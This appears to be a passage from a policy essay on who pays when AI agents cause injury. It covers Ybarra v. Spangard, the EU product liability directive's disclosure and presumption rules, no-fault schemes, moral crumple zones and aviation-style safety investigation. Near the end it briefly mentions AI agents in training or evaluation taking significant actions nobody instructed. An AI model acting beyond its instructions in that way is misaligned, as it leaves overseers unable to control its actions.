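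This did not make them all liable. Gibson expected that a trial might clear some of them, and limited the ruling to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious during treatment. At the second trial, however, a judge sitting without a jury found against all the defendants, and the appeal court upheld the result in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

A tenant is like the patient in that she can't see the prompt or the handover, while the companies can. If one company had been careless and all of them stayed silent, Ybarra's reasoning would suit her case well, and a company with a good trace could use that trace to clear itself. A case where no one is at fault fails the first condition, because AI systems make harmful mistakes even when everyone has been careful, so the mistake alone is weak evidence of negligence. Ybarra is therefore much less useful in such a case than when there is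 an unknown culprit to find.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay if the injured person shows that its product was defective and caused the damage, even when the manufacturer took every reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this rule to software, including AI. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

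The new directive covers products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products marketed before that date, so neither applied to products launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap, though some law firms' summaries still give the old wording.

#### Articles 9 and 10

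Two articles matter most to anyone who keeps records.

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Article 9, disclosure | If a claimant in court presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. Defendants can request evidence from claimants too. |
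| Article 10(1), starting point | The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. |
| Article 10(2), presumed defect | The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. |
| Article 10(3), presumed cause | If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link. |
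| Article 10(4), excessive difficulty | If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely. |
| Article 10(5), reply | The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. |

If the oxygen case happened in Germany in 2027, the tenant could show the court her message and the one-line summary. These should make a claim against the provider plausible. The provider would then have to produce its trace, its tests and probably the history of the prompt. If it refused, the court would presume that the agent was defective.

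Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has and doesn't itself require anyone to keep logs, so a provider that never recorded the handover has no record of it to disclose. The tenant might fall back on Article 10(4), or argue that the missing logs violated the AI Act. For the second argument, she would have to persuade the court that the logging duty was meant to prevent injuries like hers.

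A company that deletes its logs may also lose evidence it needs to defend itself. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years where an injury took a long time to appear. A provider may therefore need its automatic logs for far longer than the six-month minimum set by the AI Act.

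#### What happens to a shared failure

Several of the directive's rules suit cases with many contributors. Where two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from either one, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a company's liability to the injured person. A contract can't exclude that liability either, which weakens Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability, at least for the injuries and losses the directive covers.

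The gap can still reappear, because someone has to show that a product was defective. In the hard case, the provider would argue that its agent was safe until the association changed the rules. The tenant would reply that an agent handling repair requests should never drop a medical warning, whatever rules the association sets. She has a reasonable chance of winning, since courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product and what other products it would work with. But she could lose if the court decided that each component was safe enough and only the combination was dangerous. The association's new rules might not count as a product, and she would then have to sue the association under ordinary national law.

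Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. This leaves something like Matthias's gap for unknowable faults. The defence would probably not help the provider here, since engineers have long known that summaries leave things out.

Other harms fall outside the directive. BankGPT's customer, whose unsuitable mortgage costs her money, couldn't use it, because it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive wouldn't have helped Services Australia either, even if the Medicare portal had been in Europe, because only people can claim, not agencies, and a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never marketed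 or put into service.

#### How far countries have got

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 states as started, and 13, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress. It didn't list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its law on 27 October. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company on the directive alone.

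National versions also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which makes the presumptions easier to obtain. Germany has gone further on disclosure. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order suppliers, software companies and market regulators to produce evidence even if they are not being sued. A court can also appoint an expert to examine secret material, such as source code or training data, which at first only the other side's lawyers may see.

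This is an improvement for anyone tracing a fault through several companies, because a contract with the provider gives the association no rights against the provider's suppliers. However, an outside company can refuse to reveal its trade secrets. Its refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective, though the court can penalize the company if it had no right to refuse.

The directive does not apply in Great Britain. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products there too. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes a proposed presumption of defect, with a way of sharing the risk, for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027, so the housing association and its tenants will remain under the old rules for some time.

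#### The directive that never arrived

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in AI claims based on fault, such as carelessness. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Hu and colleagues still discuss the proposal's presumption of fault without mentioning the withdrawal.

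A claimant who has lost money, or whose harm came from a deployer's choices, therefore depends on her national law. Recent incidents have revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, with one Green member wanting it to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. The Act may punish a company, but it doesn't compensate the people that company harmed, so the two sides are partly discussing different problems.

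### Paying without finding fault

Legislators can go further than product liability and make someone pay without proof of carelessness or a defect. Germany did this for electric scooters in 2026. Sozialticker's *Neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (2026) explains that victims often couldn't identify the rider or prove the rider's fault, particularly with rented scooters. Under the new law, the scooter's keeper, such as a rental company, is liable whether or not anyone was at fault.

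A similar rule for AI agents would make deployers pay for physical injuries their agents cause. It would cover the hard case, because the tenant would need to show only that the association's agent contributed to her injury. Reed and colleagues warn that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. That is a stronger objection to blaming the association than to making it pay, since an association can insure itself and recover some of the money from its provider. But a small customer on a standard contract may have no right to recover anything, so the law would have to create one.

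Krook also proposes strict liability, including for users and developers, but in criminal law. This is harder to defend than strict civil liability, because a conviction declares that someone did wrong rather than only making them pay for an accident.

A no-fault scheme removes the need for a defendant. Since 1974, New Zealand has used public funds and levies to pay people injured in accidents, who in return generally can't sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower programme for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose.

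| Approach | What the injured person must show | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone was careless and caused the harm | Everyone was careful |
| Ybarra's rule | The injury suggests negligence by those in charge | Careful people cause such injuries too |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Each product was safe enough alone |
| Keeper liability | The keeper's machine caused the harm | The keeper has no money or insurance |
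| No-fault scheme | The injury is of a kind the scheme covers | Nobody has to change anything |

A fund only for AI injuries would still have to decide whether AI caused each one, which could bring back the long investigation it was meant to avoid. New Zealand's scheme largely avoids this problem by covering all kinds of accidents. But it still has to distinguish accidents from illness, and a woman whose lung disease worsened when her machine stopped might have to argue that her case was an accident.

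The EU directive allows countries to use compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company has gone bankrupt. Germany's parliament has asked its government to examine a privately funded one, but the request isn't binding. For physical injuries, keeper liability backed by compulsory insurance looks like the better starting point, because the deployer would pay higher premiums if it kept combining changes without testing them.

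### The nearest human

Better records can make an unfair accusation easier. M. Reid, the supervisor, is the only employee named in the trace of the oxygen case. The other entries refer to agents, versions and rules. Someone looking for a person to blame would find her at once, even though the date she approved was reasonable and her screen showed nothing else.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

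Uber's March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows both the strength of this idea and its limits. A self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

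The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

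Vasquez bore some responsibility, since watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person doing it for hours. A camera in the car recorded where she was looking, while no comparable recording existed of the meetings in which managers decided that one driver was enough.

The remedy is to record the earlier choices in as much detail as the last one. The association's trace should link M. Reid's approval to the people who designed her screen, set the £150 limit and decided how many approvals she should handle in a morning. If the record names only the last person in the chain, investigators should treat it as faulty.

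### Seeing without power

In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithmic systems to account. One is that revealing how a system works may change nothing if the people who see it have no power to act. They also doubt that looking inside a system is enough to understand it, since its behaviour depends on the people and institutions around it.

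The tenant could receive the full trace and still be unable to hire a lawyer. The association could see that the provider's prompt was dangerous but could not change it. Even in the dispute over Claude Code, users could count edits in thousands of session files, but only Anthropic could fix the bug.

Article 9 partly answers the objection, because a defendant that fails to disclose must overcome a presumption that its product was defective. But a claimant must sue first, and few people will do that over a minor injury. A record-keeper can test whether an organisation's transparency has any effect by asking what a reader of the log can make the organisation do. For the association, a useful minimum would be a right to suspend the agent, return to an earlier prompt and require a written answer from the provider.

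### Candour and the fear of being sued

The rules that force companies to disclose records may also discourage people from writing them. A tester who notes that a model "feels slightly off" creates evidence for a future claimant, so a cautious lawyer might tell her to phone instead. Disclosure rules are less likely to discourage automatic logging, but automatic logs don't capture doubts like hers.

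Aviation separates safety inquiries from decisions about blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes preventing further accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation. US federal law bars claimants from using the NTSB's accident reports in civil suits for damages, although courts can still see much of the factual evidence. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

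Under the Montreal Convention, an airline on an international flight is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident without proof of fault, up to about 152,000 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies). The airline can avoid liability above that amount by proving that it wasn't negligent. Because much of the compensation doesn't depend on the investigation's findings, it is easier to keep blame out of the investigation.

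AI companies and regulators could adopt the same division. Courts would still have access to logs, prompts, test results and records of who approved a change. The law would protect statements that people make afterwards to a safety investigator, unless those statements reveal deliberate harm or gross recklessness. Objections written before a launch should remain available to courts, because companies could otherwise hide a warning by filing it as safety material. A forum needs to examine choices such as OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers on GPT-4o.

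A serious weakness in the comparison with aviation is that accident investigators can demand evidence by law, whereas METR's staff spent six days inside OpenAI on terms the company had agreed to. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for responding when an AI agent in training or evaluation takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, but they are voluntary. Protecting candid witnesses would be worth much more if an independent investigator also had the power to call them.
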